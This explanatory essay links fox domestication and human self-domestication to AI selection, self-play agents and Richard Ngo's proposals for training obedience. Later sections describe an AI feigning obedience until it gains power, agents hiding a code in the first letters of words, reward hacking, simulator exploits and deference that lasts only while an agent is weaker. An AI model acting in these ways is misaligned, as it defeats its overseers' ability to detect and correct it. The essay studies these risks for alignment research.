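The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia in 1959. He suspected that many typical features of domestic animals, such as floppy ears and white patches, were side effects of selection for tameness. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) reports that he started with 30 males and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Lyudmila Trut ran the experiment with him and continued it after his death in 1985.

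The team selected only for tameness. Every month, starting when a pup was one month old, an experimenter offered it food while trying to stroke it. They did this once in a cage and once in an enclosure, where the pup could approach either the person or another pup. At seven or eight months the team graded the foxes. Those that fled or bit got the lowest grade, those that put up with handling got the next, and those that wagged their tails and whined got the highest. In the sixth generation some foxes whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters, so the team added an "elite" grade. Nobody trained the foxes, and most lived in cages with little human contact, so that differences between them would reflect their genes.

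Elite pups made up about 2 percent of the sixth generation and 10 percent of the seventh, according to Undark's *How to Tame a Fox and Build a Dog*. Trut gives 18 percent for the tenth generation, 35 percent for the twentieth, and 70 to 80 percent after 30 to 35 generations.

Such quick change is roughly what genetics would predict. Trut's group attributed about 35 percent of the variation in the foxes' defensive response to genes. The standard estimate of what selection achieves in one generation is

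$$R = h^2 S$$

where S is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average, h² is the share of variation that offspring inherit, and R is the shift in the offspring's average. In the years before 1999, only the tamest 4 or 5 percent of males and 20 percent of females typically bred. If scores follow a bell curve, those parents are about 1.7 standard deviations above average, and their offspring gain 0.35 × 1.7, or about 0.6. Ten generations at that rate would make the average fox tamer than practically any of the founders. The real gain was probably smaller, since selection uses up variation and offspring do not inherit every genetic effect in this simple way.

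Selecting foxes for tame behaviour seems to have changed what they want, rather than just producing foxes that are as frightened as their ancestors but keep still when a hand comes near. Trut found that after 12 generations, the foxes' resting levels of corticosteroids, which are stress hormones, had fallen to slightly more than half those of a control group, and after 28 to 30 generations they had halved again. Ordinary pups first show fear at six weeks, the tame ones at nine weeks or later. The elite foxes also seek people out, which an animal that was only hiding its fear would have no reason to do. It helped that foxes cannot work out what the test is for, and so cannot fake tameness to pass it.

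The change was also narrow. When tested in groups, tame pups snarled fiercely at one another as they competed for the handler's attention. The breeders had selected against hostility to people, and rivalry between foxes survived. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* concludes that domestication mostly changes how easily a behaviour is triggered and leaves the basic motives unchanged. Red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, became calmer when researchers bred them for less fear of humans, but remained just as keen to perch and bathe in dust.

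In 1970 the institute began a separate line of foxes bred for aggression. According to Johnson, Wittgenstein and colleagues (2015) in *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, the breeders chose foxes by how far away a person was when the caged animal turned hostile and how fierce it became. These foxes are difficult to handle. Breeders can evidently make the same species tamer or more aggressive, though selection does not work on every individual. *Topography of violent intraspecific aggression in a subset of dogs* notes that many dogs from fighting lines are not aggressive towards other dogs, despite breeding and training.

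Johnson and colleagues also compared the DNA of 20 tame and 20 aggressive foxes at about 48,000 points where foxes differ. The two lines differed significantly at 68 of them, including three in a region that earlier work had linked to behaviour. In *Red fox genome assembly identifies genomic regions*, Kukekova and Johnson later compared both lines with unselected foxes. The tamest foxes have a version of a gene called SorCS1 that the aggressive line lacks, but Kukekova told the University of Illinois that no single gene accounts for tameness. Dugatkin (2018), in *The silver fox domestication experiment*, describes another study that found more than a hundred genes whose activity in the front of the brain differed between tame and aggressive foxes. Belyaev knew none of this when he started, which shows that a breeder can change a motive without understanding how it works, much as developers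 do with neural networks.

### Where the foxes came from

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) shows that the experiment began with farm-bred foxes. Dugatkin had described them as what amounted to wild foxes. Farmers on Prince Edward Island in Canada had been breeding foxes since the late 1800s, and in 1928 a promoter of the trade supplied 65 pairs to start fur farms in Russia. Maternal DNA from 24 of the experimental foxes traced entirely to Canadian animals. Photographs from the 1920s show island foxes feeding near people and one lying in a man's arms. Trut herself had said that the founders were farm foxes and tamer than wild ones, so the error came mostly from people retelling the story.

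The criticism most weakens Belyaev's theory about side effects. White patches and floppy ears already occurred on the Canadian farms. White patches were more common in the tame line than in unselected foxes (12 percent against 1 percent), but floppy ears were only slightly more common (0.23 percent against 0.17 percent). Both populations were small enough for such differences to arise by chance. Lord and colleagues found no evidence that, within the tame line, tamer foxes were more likely to have unusual ears or coats.

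The foxes did become tamer, but the explanation is different. Selection worked so fast because it spread a tendency that some foxes already had. Belyaev's group also tried wild river otters, but gave up when few of them would breed in captivity. Anyone who hopes to select AI systems for docility should therefore ask how docile the systems were before selection began.

### Did humans domesticate themselves?

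The primatologist Richard Wrangham believes that early humans went through a similar process with no outside breeder. His book *The Goodness Paradox* (2019) starts from the puzzle that people fight far less within their own communities than chimpanzees do, yet also plan wars and executions.

Wrangham's answer depends on distinguishing reactive aggression from planned aggression, which he calls proactive. Reactive aggression is a hot-tempered response to a threat or an insult, as in a bar fight. Planned aggression is a deliberate attack, such as an ambush, and the attackers usually wait until they are unlikely to get hurt. He thinks humans have an unusually weak tendency towards reactive aggression and a strong one towards planned aggression.

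Wrangham thinks the cause was a form of capital punishment. A strong male ape can bully the others because each of them is weaker than he is. Once our ancestors could talk well enough to conspire, the weaker men could kill a bully together at little risk to themselves. Wrangham thinks this went on for some 300,000 years. Over those roughly 12,000 generations, even weak selection against a violent temper could have had a large effect.

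A simple calculation shows why punishment of this kind might leave planned aggression in place. Suppose an attack gains the attacker b, and the group punishes him with probability p at a cost to him of c. On average the attack pays only if

$$b > pc$$

If the benefit of an attack (b) is 10 and the harm from punishment (c) is 100, a man who plans will attack only when the chance of punishment is below 10 percent. A hot-tempered man attacks whatever the odds, often in front of everyone, so men like him receive most of the punishment. The executioners had to plan a killing and carry it out calmly, and they were the ones who survived. Punishment may therefore have favoured planned aggression. If this is right, penalising challenges to a stronger party made people less likely to lash out but did not stop them attacking when the odds were good, a combination that would be unwelcome in an AI.

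Some evidence supports the hypothesis. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm collected accounts of foraging peoples who killed men for trying to dominate the group, so such coalitions do form. Human faces also became smaller over time and men's skulls became more like women's, changes similar to those Trut reported in her tame foxes.

The argument from skulls is shaky, however. Lord and colleagues cite measurements in which skull shape did not distinguish the selected foxes from the others. They also compared ten publications on the supposed package of domestic traits and found no trait that appeared in all ten. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* attributes the package to changes in reproduction. If smaller faces can arise without selection for tameness, they are weak evidence that human ancestors selected against bullies. We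 also can't tell from recent foragers how often people executed bullies 300,000 years ago.

Another objection to self-domestication is that people may have gained self-control instead, which *Human Social Evolution* (2020) presents as the alternative. They might feel as much anger as before but be better at holding it back. Both accounts predict fewer fights, but they predict different behavior when self-control fails or is no longer worth the effort. Measuring stress hormones helped settle a similar question for the foxes, but nobody can take such measurements from human ancestors.

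### Would an AI want to dominate?

If the drive to dominate has a history of this kind, a mind that did not evolve might lack it. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, argued this in a 2019 article. They think people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate because the two went together in our primate ancestors. "In AI, intelligence and survival are decoupled", they wrote, in a passage that *the selfish machine* quotes.

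Domestication has made animals much tamer while changing their cognitive abilities only slightly, according to the same review that describes the junglefowl. This supports part of Zador and LeCun's argument, because it suggests that aggression and intelligence can vary separately. But their argument rules out only instinct as a source of the drive for survival and power, and instrumental convergence could still lead an AI to seek both.

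Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, disputes their premise. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that AI systems do undergo natural selection. They meet Lewontin's conditions because they vary, new models inherit features from old ones, and companies keep and copy the ones that succeed. Hendrycks expects competition to make companies and governments increasingly hand decisions to the most effective agents, and he thinks those agents will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking. In nature, altruism usually evolves because it helps relatives or because others return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that either condition would hold for AIs much more capable than people.

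### Blind and guided selection

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich wrote *The Selfish Machine* in reply. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but note that dog breeding does too, and most dogs are friendly. In their view, Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the survivors.

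To make the difference precise, they borrow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's scheme for grading processes as more or less Darwinian on several features. In the clearest cases, copying is accurate but not perfect, and individuals inherit their traits from a few parents. Success also depends on an individual's traits rather than luck, and small changes in those traits usually make small differences to its success. Many processes are only partly Darwinian. For example, the most infectious computer viruses spread best, but most of them never mutate.

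On this scale, AI development looks rather un-Darwinian. Companies borrow ideas from competitors, which mixes the lines of descent, and engineers sometimes redesign a system from scratch. Boudry and Friederich give most weight to foresight. Engineers choose many of the variations with some idea of their effects, and, above all, people decide which systems to keep. Even if the variations were random, that would matter much less as long as the people selecting among them knew what they wanted.

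The reply refutes the claim that any competition breeds selfishness, but it is less reassuring about what the people doing the selecting will want. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since people breed some dogs to be vicious and an army might select the most lethal AI. On commercial pressure, they argue that flying grew safer while airlines competed because passengers and regulators punished accidents. But an AI's willingness to seize power is much harder for customers to see than a plane crash, so they have little to punish until the AI acts on it.

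A similar problem arises when people select AIs. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", whereas nature acts on the whole organism. Darwin meant it as praise for nature, but it also describes the weak point of guided selection. An AI that understood how people were selecting it could hide whatever they were selecting against. Boudry and Friederich answer that this worry is close to circular, because an AI would hide selfish aims only if it already had some. They add that in a Darwinian version of the story, selfishness would have to build up over many generations of AI without the designers noticing and selecting against it.

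That is a fair answer to Hendrycks, whose argument is supposed to explain where selfishness comes from, but a weak one to someone who worries about AI for other reasons. A selfish aim might arise once, by accident or as a means to something else, and selection for tame behaviour would then fail to remove it. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge such scenarios but set them aside as not Darwinian.

Their reassurance also depends on people keeping control of reproduction. Biologists commonly use this control as a test of domestication, and house cats only partly pass because most of them choose their own mates. An AI would "go feral" if it copied itself without supervision, as a computer virus does. If the copies also varied and competed for computing power or money, Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the result could be very dangerous.

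AI systems might instead design their own successors. Boudry and Friederich point out that the AI would choose with foresight, so this would not be blind selection either. But the argument from domestication depends on people choosing traits that suit people, and an AI making the choices may not share their preferences.

### The breeders stayed stronger

No domestic species has ever been able to overpower humanity or control its own breeding for long against human wishes, even though some animals, such as horses, are stronger than a person. Tameness has only been tested while people held the power, so breeders never had to find out whether animals would still defer to them without it. Boudry observes that cattle and pigs still kick and struggle when in distress, after thousands of years of selection for docility. Breeders could tolerate this resistance because they could always overcome it.

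The foxes came closest to a test when some escaped from the farm. They stayed away for days, but all eventually came back. They may have been attached to people, as the hormones and the licking suggest. But Trut thought they would probably have died in the wild, so even a fox that cared nothing for its keepers would have been better off returning.

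## Game-playing agents trained against each other

A neural network starts as a list of random numbers, whereas Belyaev's foxes had fears and attachments before selective breeding began. Researchers have trained many networks by making them play against copies of themselves or other learning networks, with few or no human examples. If AI systems resemble people only because they imitate them, these agents should be among the most alien ever built.

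### How self-play works

The best-known case is AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). Its network takes in a position and produces a probability for every possible move and a prediction of the game's result. Training then repeats a cycle:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue, using the network to pick promising lines and to judge where they lead.
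2. It stores the positions, the moves that this search favoured and the result of each game.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the network so that its own move probabilities come closer to the search's preferences, and its predictions closer to the results.
4. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The part of the cost that concerns moves is

$$-\sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

where π_a is the weight the search gave to move a and p_a is the probability the network gave it. The cost is high when the network thought a move unlikely and the search preferred it. Because the search looks further ahead than the network can alone, it plays slightly better, so the network always has something to learn from it.

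The agents play randomly at first. Programmers set the rules and the scoring, and the games get harder because the opponent improves at the same rate as the player. Researchers call this kind of process an autocurriculum, a series of increasingly hard challenges that agents create for one another by adapting to each other.

### Human concepts in a network that never saw a human game

To find out whether such a network thinks in human terms, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts among its internal numbers. They took positions from human games and calculated the value of each concept in each position, such as how freely the pieces can move. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that adds up a small selection of the network's internal numbers to estimate that value, and tested it on 30,000 new positions.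 The measure of success was

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the probe}}{\text{squared error of always guessing the average}}$$

so a perfect probe scores 1 and a useless one 0.

AlphaZero's network encoded many chess concepts, including whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. It also encoded the overall score that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, gives to a position. After 64,000 of the network's million training steps, probes for this score reached an r² above 0.75. When McGrath and colleagues worked out how much each piece contributed to AlphaZero's predictions, the values approached those that human beginners learn.

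Probes did poorly on other concepts, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, and a few concepts scored close to zero throughout training. AlphaZero may not use these concepts, or it may spread them over more internal numbers than the probes could use.

The figure of 0.75 measures how much of a human score one can recover from the network, not how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is human-like. A probe can also detect something that only correlates with the concept. Still, the study rules out the explanation that AI networks have human-like concepts only because they learn from human data. Chess itself seems to make some of these concepts useful to anyone who plays it well.

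Chance determined which of two similarly good chess moves AlphaZero came to prefer. In a standard opening called the Ruy Lopez, Black has two main replies that chess theorists consider about equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90 percent, and the other two strongly preferred the alternative. The training process was the same each time, so someone who knew it could have predicted that AlphaZero would choose a good reply, but not which one. If goals behave the same way, training will determine only those that affect the score, and the rest will depend on chance.

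### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A probe can only find concepts that someone has already named. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, therefore searched for ideas that human players lacked. They began with positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed, and compared the line of play that the program chose with lines it considered and rejected. For each comparison they looked for a direction v in the network's internal numbers such that

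$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step t, where z⁺ stands for the internal numbers along the chosen line and z⁻ for those along a rejected one. Of the directions that met this condition, they took one that used as few of the numbers as possible. The reasoning is that AlphaZero chose the line because it contained more of something, and v is a guess at what that something is.

Fewer than 2 percent of the candidate concepts passed the next two tests. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if they could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not already have it, which eliminated 97.6 percent. They then dropped 27.1 percent of the remainder because patterns from human games could account for them. Many of the rejected candidates were familiar ideas or applied to a single position, so they were not necessarily beyond human understanding. The search also covered only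 concepts that a simple direction can represent, so nobody knows what fraction of AlphaZero's knowledge the remaining concepts make up. As a rough indication, AlphaZero's games produced about 5 percent more independent patterns in a late layer of the network than human games did.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each attempted 12 or 16 puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then attempted a new set. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 percent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42, and 38 to 44. In total, correct answers rose from about 13 out of 52 to 24. The smallest improvement was one puzzle, and no comparison group took both tests without the lesson, so some of the gain may have come from the second set being easier. But the players' comments suggest real learning, because they could follow the plans once they saw them, even when a move struck them as "not natural".

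The ideas were unfamiliar mainly because AlphaZero weighed familiar things differently. It gave less weight than people do to keeping valuable pieces and more to space and active pieces. Schut and colleagues suggest that several such differences come from training. Nothing in AlphaZero's cost function penalised a slow win, so it sometimes took longer to win where a tired human would simplify the game. It had only ever played against itself, so it looked for the best move against a perfect opponent, while people set traps. Someone who read the cost function could have predicted the slow wins, though probably not the queen sacrifice in one of the puzzles.

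### Where conventions matter

A good chess move is good whoever plays it, but driving on the right works only if other drivers do it too. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn that training self-driving cars purely by self-play can produce "effective but alien driving conventions" that do not fit with human drivers. *SPACeR* (2025) describes the same problem. Copies of one program can settle on any convention that works among themselves, much as different runs of AlphaZero settled on different replies.

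Cornelisse and colleagues remedied this by adding a term to training that pulled the program towards recorded human driving. They needed only 30 minutes of recordings, 2,500 times less than comparable methods that learn by imitation. The trained program coordinated with human trajectories it had not trained on. This supports the view that human data will make AI behaviour familiar, at least where the designers know which behaviour they want to match.

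Mistakes in the reward also affect what agents learn through self-play. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained driving agents on the map of a real city and found that they exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic lights (reward hacking). The reward also gave them no reason to stop at stop signs. Some traffic rules emerged because the agents had to avoid other cars, but the agents had no reason to keep following a rule that neither the reward nor the other agents enforced.

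### Apples and wolves

Whether agents become aggressive depends on what they gain from it. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues tested this with two simple computer games. In Gathering, two players collect apples, each worth one point, and can fire a beam at each other. A player hit twice is out of the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns no points, so the only benefit is having the apples to oneself while the rival is out.

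After 40 million steps of training, agents attacked often when apples grew back slowly or a hit removed the rival for a long time. They attacked less when apples were plentiful. Agents with larger networks attacked more. Leibo and colleagues' explanation was that hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, so a small network has trouble learning to do it.

Their other game, Wolfpack, supports this explanation. Two wolves chase a prey, and when one catches it, both score if the other is close by. A joint catch is worth more than a solitary one. Wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint catch was larger or when the partner could be further away and still score. Larger networks made agents more cooperative in this game, because coordinating with a partner is harder than hunting alone. The extra capacity helped agents learn whichever profitable behaviour was more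 difficult, so its effect on aggression depended on the game.

The result is useful because it shows that the same kind of agent can become peaceful or violent depending on features of the game that the researchers could vary. We can't use it to estimate how aggressive a modern system would be, and the networks were tiny by today's standards, with two hidden layers of 32 units.

### Hide-and-seek

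OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment illustrates how far an autocurriculum can go. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. Hiders scored 1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and seekers scored the reverse. Hiders had the first 40 percent of each game to prepare. Agents could move objects and lock them in place, but got no reward for doing so.

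At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games, hiders began to build shelters from boxes. Another 75 million games later, seekers had learned to push ramps against the walls and climb in. After only 10 million more, hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there before the seekers could move.

After 380 million games in total, seekers were using a locked ramp to climb onto a box and then "surfing" the box to the shelter. Baker and colleagues had expected the contest to end before this stage. Surfing worked because the simulator let an agent push itself along even when off the ground, and a box it was gripping moved with it. Hiders responded by locking every box before building anything.

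Locking up the ramps is a small example of instrumental convergence. The hiders' score depended only on staying out of sight, but they learned to deprive their rivals of tools, as agents with many other goals would. Competition seems to have mattered. Baker and colleagues also trained agents that were rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations instead of for competing, and these moved boxes far less once unfamiliarity was measured across the whole scene. The AI researcher Richard Ngo goes further, claiming that pressures that emerge between agents can outweigh the reward function. In hide-and-seek, though, the pressure came from the reward, because without it the rivals would have had no reason to look for each other.

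A forecaster might have predicted that hiders would try to control the tools. The surfing was much harder to foresee, even for the people who designed the game and knew the exact reward. Surfing is alien behaviour, because no child playing hide-and-seek can do it, but the agents did it for the same purpose as a child who climbs over a wall.

### New partners and new games

The agents in Gathering and hide-and-seek played in the environments they had trained in. We would have better grounds for calling an agent cooperative or aggressive in general if it showed the same tendency with other partners and in other games. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test games, lets agents practise a game without limit and then tests them in it with strangers. According to *Beyond the high score* (2025), entries in a Melting Pot contest were scored on the average return of the agents under test, so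 a group could do well by exploiting strangers in any game where that raised its return.

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reports that agents trained only by self-play can cooperate with unfamiliar partners, including people, in environments they have never seen. The agents had trained in many different environments instead of one. This is encouraging, because many researchers had assumed that self-play teaches an agent to cooperate only with its own copies. But these were cooperative games, in which an agent scores by helping its partner, so they didn't test whether it would pass up a chance to gain at its partner's expense.

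The usual test of whether agents will cooperate is the prisoner's dilemma. In Leibo and colleagues' version, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that ordinary learning agents defected continuously when they played the game repeatedly. In 2018, researchers built agents that accounted for how their actions would change what the other player learned. To the researchers' surprise, these agents rediscovered tit-for-tat, a strategy of cooperating first and defecting only after the other player does.

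It is easy to see why tit-for-tat keeps a selfish partner in line. Suppose the partner values a point in the next round at γ times a point now. Always cooperating is worth 3/(1 − γ) to it, and always defecting is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ), so cooperation pays at least as well if

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \ge 4 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

which holds when γ is at least 1/3. A patient player therefore cooperates. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes a study in which more weight on the future did spread cooperation, until everyone cooperated. Yet Leibo and colleagues had found that patient agents defected more, probably because in Gathering it takes time to remove a rival and the extra apples come later. The same trait led to peace in one game and attacks in another, depending on which behaviour paid off later.

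If a partner cannot retaliate and always cooperates, a player gets 4 points per round by defecting and only 3 by cooperating, however patient it is. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) found something similar in trained agents. Some of its agents had learned to identify their opponent's type during a game and adapt to it without changing their parameters. New agents trained against one of these learned to extort it, exploiting its adaptation to take a larger share of the points. When two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Agents trained with a varied mix of opponents also ended up cooperating.

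That is good evidence that selfish learners can reach cooperation without anyone rewarding it directly. But this cooperation is conditional, and it lasts because the other side can respond. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) aims for this deliberately, with an agent that keeps cooperating with a willing partner and resists one that exploits it. That goal makes sense among equals, but it would be much less reassuring in an AI whose human partners were losing their ability to retaliate.

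### Motives or habits

It is unclear whether any of these agents has motives, or only habits that suit its game. AlphaZero comes closest to having a motive, because its search compares where different moves lead and favours those with the best predicted result. But its programmers built in that procedure and defined what counts as winning, so its goal is predictable for the same reason a thermostat's is. AlphaZero can't want anything beyond the board because it has no way to represent it.

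The Gathering agents worked differently. For each situation s and action a, their network stored an estimate Q(s, a) of the points to come, and training corrected it after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, γ is the weight on future reward and α is the size of the correction. Firing at a rival gains a high value because the agent tended to get apples afterwards. The agent doesn't need to represent that connection, and if firing stopped leading to apples, it would keep firing until further training lowered that value. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers only cooperation that arises "by habit" and not through deliberation.

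Baker and colleagues ran tests relevant to the same question on agents trained to play hide-and-seek. They gave the agents five new tasks with the same objects as in the game. The agents did slightly better than the comparison groups on three of the tasks. But they learned to build a shelter around a cylinder more slowly than agents with no prior training, even though they had built shelters for hundreds of millions of games. This suggests that they had learned a routine for hide-and-seek rather than a general ability to build. The tests don't show whether the agents wanted to stay hidden, because the shelter task had no seekers.

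A more capable system could differ from the hide-and-seek agents in ways that matter more than size. It could work out what its training rewards and act accordingly, whereas those agents had no information about the people training them. They exploited the simulator whenever that raised their score, and did so where their trainers could see it, so they provide no evidence on whether an agent would behave well only because it was being watched. Self-play also pairs each agent with an opponent of about its own strength, so these agents never had to decide whether to obey someone much more powerful.

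## A proposal to train agents to obey instead of compete

The agents in Gathering and hide-and-seek learned to compete because competing earned them more reward. In 2020 Richard Ngo proposed using the same kind of training to teach obedience, in simulated worlds built so that agents do best by following instructions. The proposal is a useful test case because he wanted agents that would keep obeying after they became powerful, which is much harder to train than obedience in an agent that has no choice.

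### Motives that come from rivals

In *Multi-agent safety* (2020), Ngo imagines agents that live in a large virtual world and earn reward for gathering food. To get more food than their rivals, they might work out the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate and form coalitions, even though none of these skills earns reward directly. Ngo therefore predicts that these agents' most intelligent behaviour will come from the pressure they put on each other, much as OpenAI's hiders learned to lock up ramps without being directly rewarded for it.

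Ngo distinguishes this from instrumental convergence, which concerns what an agent will do once it has a goal. He asks how an agent gets its goals. If gathering resources and building coalitions helped in almost every situation during training, an agent may come to pursue them for their own sake.

In a simulated world, it is often unclear what would count as bad behaviour, which makes the obvious remedy of penalising it hard to apply. An agent that hoards virtual food harms nobody, and the developers don't care about the food because they run the simulation only to teach general skills. Afterwards they would give the agent a much shorter course of training on real work, called fine-tuning.

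Ngo thinks fine-tuning would come too late to change what the agent wants. He gives the example of an agent that has learned to want resources and is then trained as a company's chief executive, a role in which its developers do not want it to hoard anything for itself. The agent could lose its desire for resources, or it could realise that the best way to get them in the long run is to feign obedience until it has more power. Researchers call an agent that does this a schemer. In either case, it would look like a good chief executive. Ngo considers the pretence more likely because it takes only one more inference, whereas losing the desire means undoing something that training strengthened for a very long time.

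That comparison is plausible but rough. The extra inference helps only an agent that already plans far beyond its current job, and nobody knows whether it is easier for gradient descent to add an inference to a network than to weaken a desire. The argument does show that good behaviour after fine-tuning is poor evidence about whether training added the inference or weakened the desire.

Ngo proposes putting human instructions into the simulated world during the long first phase of training, with a large reward for obeying and a large penalty for disobeying. The instructions should often go against what the agents already want. If people only told an agent to do things that also brought it food, a greedy agent would earn the same reward as an obedient one, but only the obedient one would follow an order to give its food away. Ngo would even include some orders that people would hate to see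 carried out in reality, so that agents learn to follow instructions rather than just do what people usually like. The orders should also come clearly and directly from humans. He suggests that evolution failed to make people want inclusive genetic fitness because the concept was too abstract for their motivational systems to pick up, and "do what this person tells you" is much more concrete.

One reader of the post doubted that the agents would learn even that. If developers order agents to jump and reward those that stay off the ground longest, the agents will learn to leap from cliffs or climb trees. And once everyone obeys a voice from the sky, an agent can get food by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food". Agents would then learn to distrust any instruction that was not in exactly the format they were used to. Ngo told another reader that he meant obedience to the spirit of an instruction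 and not just its wording. That is the right target, but an automatic scoring program has to decide whether an agent followed the spirit, and agents will exploit its mistakes.

### The planner and the worker

Ngo described a more detailed version in a follow-up post that September. He started from the evolution of altruism, which can spread when cooperative individuals meet each other more often than they would by chance. People increase their chances of meeting cooperators by recognising relatives, watching how others behave and choosing their company. Ngo thinks humans would have evolved to be much more altruistic if broad features of their environment had been different. For example, they would have found it easier to cooperate if they could have seen directly into one another's brains. He offers this only as an aid to intuition, but it suggests that developers could shape agents' motives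 by changing the structure of a training environment as well as its rewards.

Developers could encourage cooperation more simply by giving each agent a share of the others' reward. Ngo expects that to work, but he worries that the agents would still learn to want resources, since resources help an agent to benefit others too. He wants an agent that has no goals of its own and cares only about fulfilling someone else's. His suggested training works like this:

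1. A planner receives detailed instructions, in ordinary language, for a task that is too complicated for it to do alone.
2. A worker does not see the instructions. It receives only short commands or feedback from the planner.
3. Both get the same reward, so the worker does well only if it pays attention to what the planner wants.
4. The instructions and the reward change, even partway through a task.
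5. The worker practises on a very wide range of tasks and with many different planners.

Suppose the planner has to get a tower built from blue blocks and can only say "higher" or "not that one". A worker that had learned to like building towers would do well until the instructions changed to digging a trench. Because the instructions can change at any moment, the worker also can't work out the goal once and then stop listening. Practising with many planners should prevent it from learning to obey only one of them. Ngo hopes that, for every unwanted goal the worker might pick up, pursuing it will score worse than following the planner on at least one task.

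The pair may also develop a private code, and a worker that understands only that code will not understand a human. One reader pointed out that nothing in the reward makes the pair speak English, and suggested penalising the planner for any message that a language model does not recognise as English. But the reader admitted that the planner could still hide a code in the first letters of sensible words.

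Ngo suggests three further changes to the training environment. The first is specialisation, giving each agent only limited abilities or information. A worker that sees everything the planner sees, and is also more intelligent, will sometimes do better by overruling it, so limiting what workers see gives them more reason to obey. The second is to make agents depend on knowledge that others pass on, perhaps through a permanent record that all of them can read and write, so that listening works better than working everything out alone. The third is to set tasks that need large-scale coordination. One agent acting alone would achieve little on them, and the others might learn to detect and punish disobedience because it hurts them all.

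These changes would probably produce more obedient behaviour, but by making the worker need the planner. Suppose the worker must open the right one of ten boxes. Guessing will succeed one time in ten, and following a planner whose commands are right nine times in ten will earn nine times as much reward. A worker that cares only about the shared reward will therefore obey. If it later becomes able to find the right box by itself 95 percent of the time, it will do better by ignoring the planner. People worry most about AI systems that know more than their overseers, and specialisation prevents that situation from arising in training.

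The worker also never gives up anything by obeying, because its reward is always the same as the planner's. The instructions in Ngo's earlier post required agents to act against their own interests, so they are a better test of whether an agent will obey when doing so means giving something up. A developer could combine the two schemes, for instance by sometimes giving the worker better information than the planner and still penalising it for overruling a command.

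### Two kinds of deference with the same score

A simple contest shows what such penalties can and cannot teach. The numbers are only an illustration. A learner and an opponent both want a prize worth 4. The opponent always fights, and the learner can fight or defer. Losing a fight costs 6, and deferring earns 0. If x is the learner's chance of winning, fighting is worth on average

$$4x - 6(1 - x) = 10x - 6$$

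The stronger side wins 90 percent of fights. A weaker learner therefore gets −5 on average by fighting, and a stronger one gets +3.

If the learner is always weaker during training, it will learn to defer. But "always defer" and "defer when weaker" then earn the same score, so more training of this kind cannot separate them. Something other than the reward determines what the learner would do if it became stronger, just as chance settled which of two equally good chess openings AlphaZero preferred. The bias of neural networks towards simple functions might favour "always defer", because it does not require keeping track of who is stronger. That advantage disappears if the agent has already learned to judge strength for some other purpose, as agents trained by competing with each other would have.

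Developers could instead include contests in which the learner is stronger. Doing only this makes things worse, because the learner gains 3 by fighting in those contests and so learns to defer only when weaker. Developers would also have to penalise it by more than 3 for fighting when stronger. The table gives the average score per contest for four ways of behaving.

| Behaviour | Learner always weaker | Learner stronger half the time | The same, with a penalty of 4 for fighting when stronger |
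|---|---|---|---|
| Always fight | −5 | −1 | −3 |
| Defer only when weaker | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Always defer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer whenever fighting is likely to cost more than it gains | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

The penalty eliminates the agent that defers only when weaker, but not the agent that defers whenever it expects to do worse by fighting, which includes every contest where it expects the penalty. If this second agent correctly predicts what each choice will earn, it never scores below the agent that always defers, whatever the particular numbers, because it can always choose to defer too. Its deference is still conditional, but now depends on the penalty as well as on strength.

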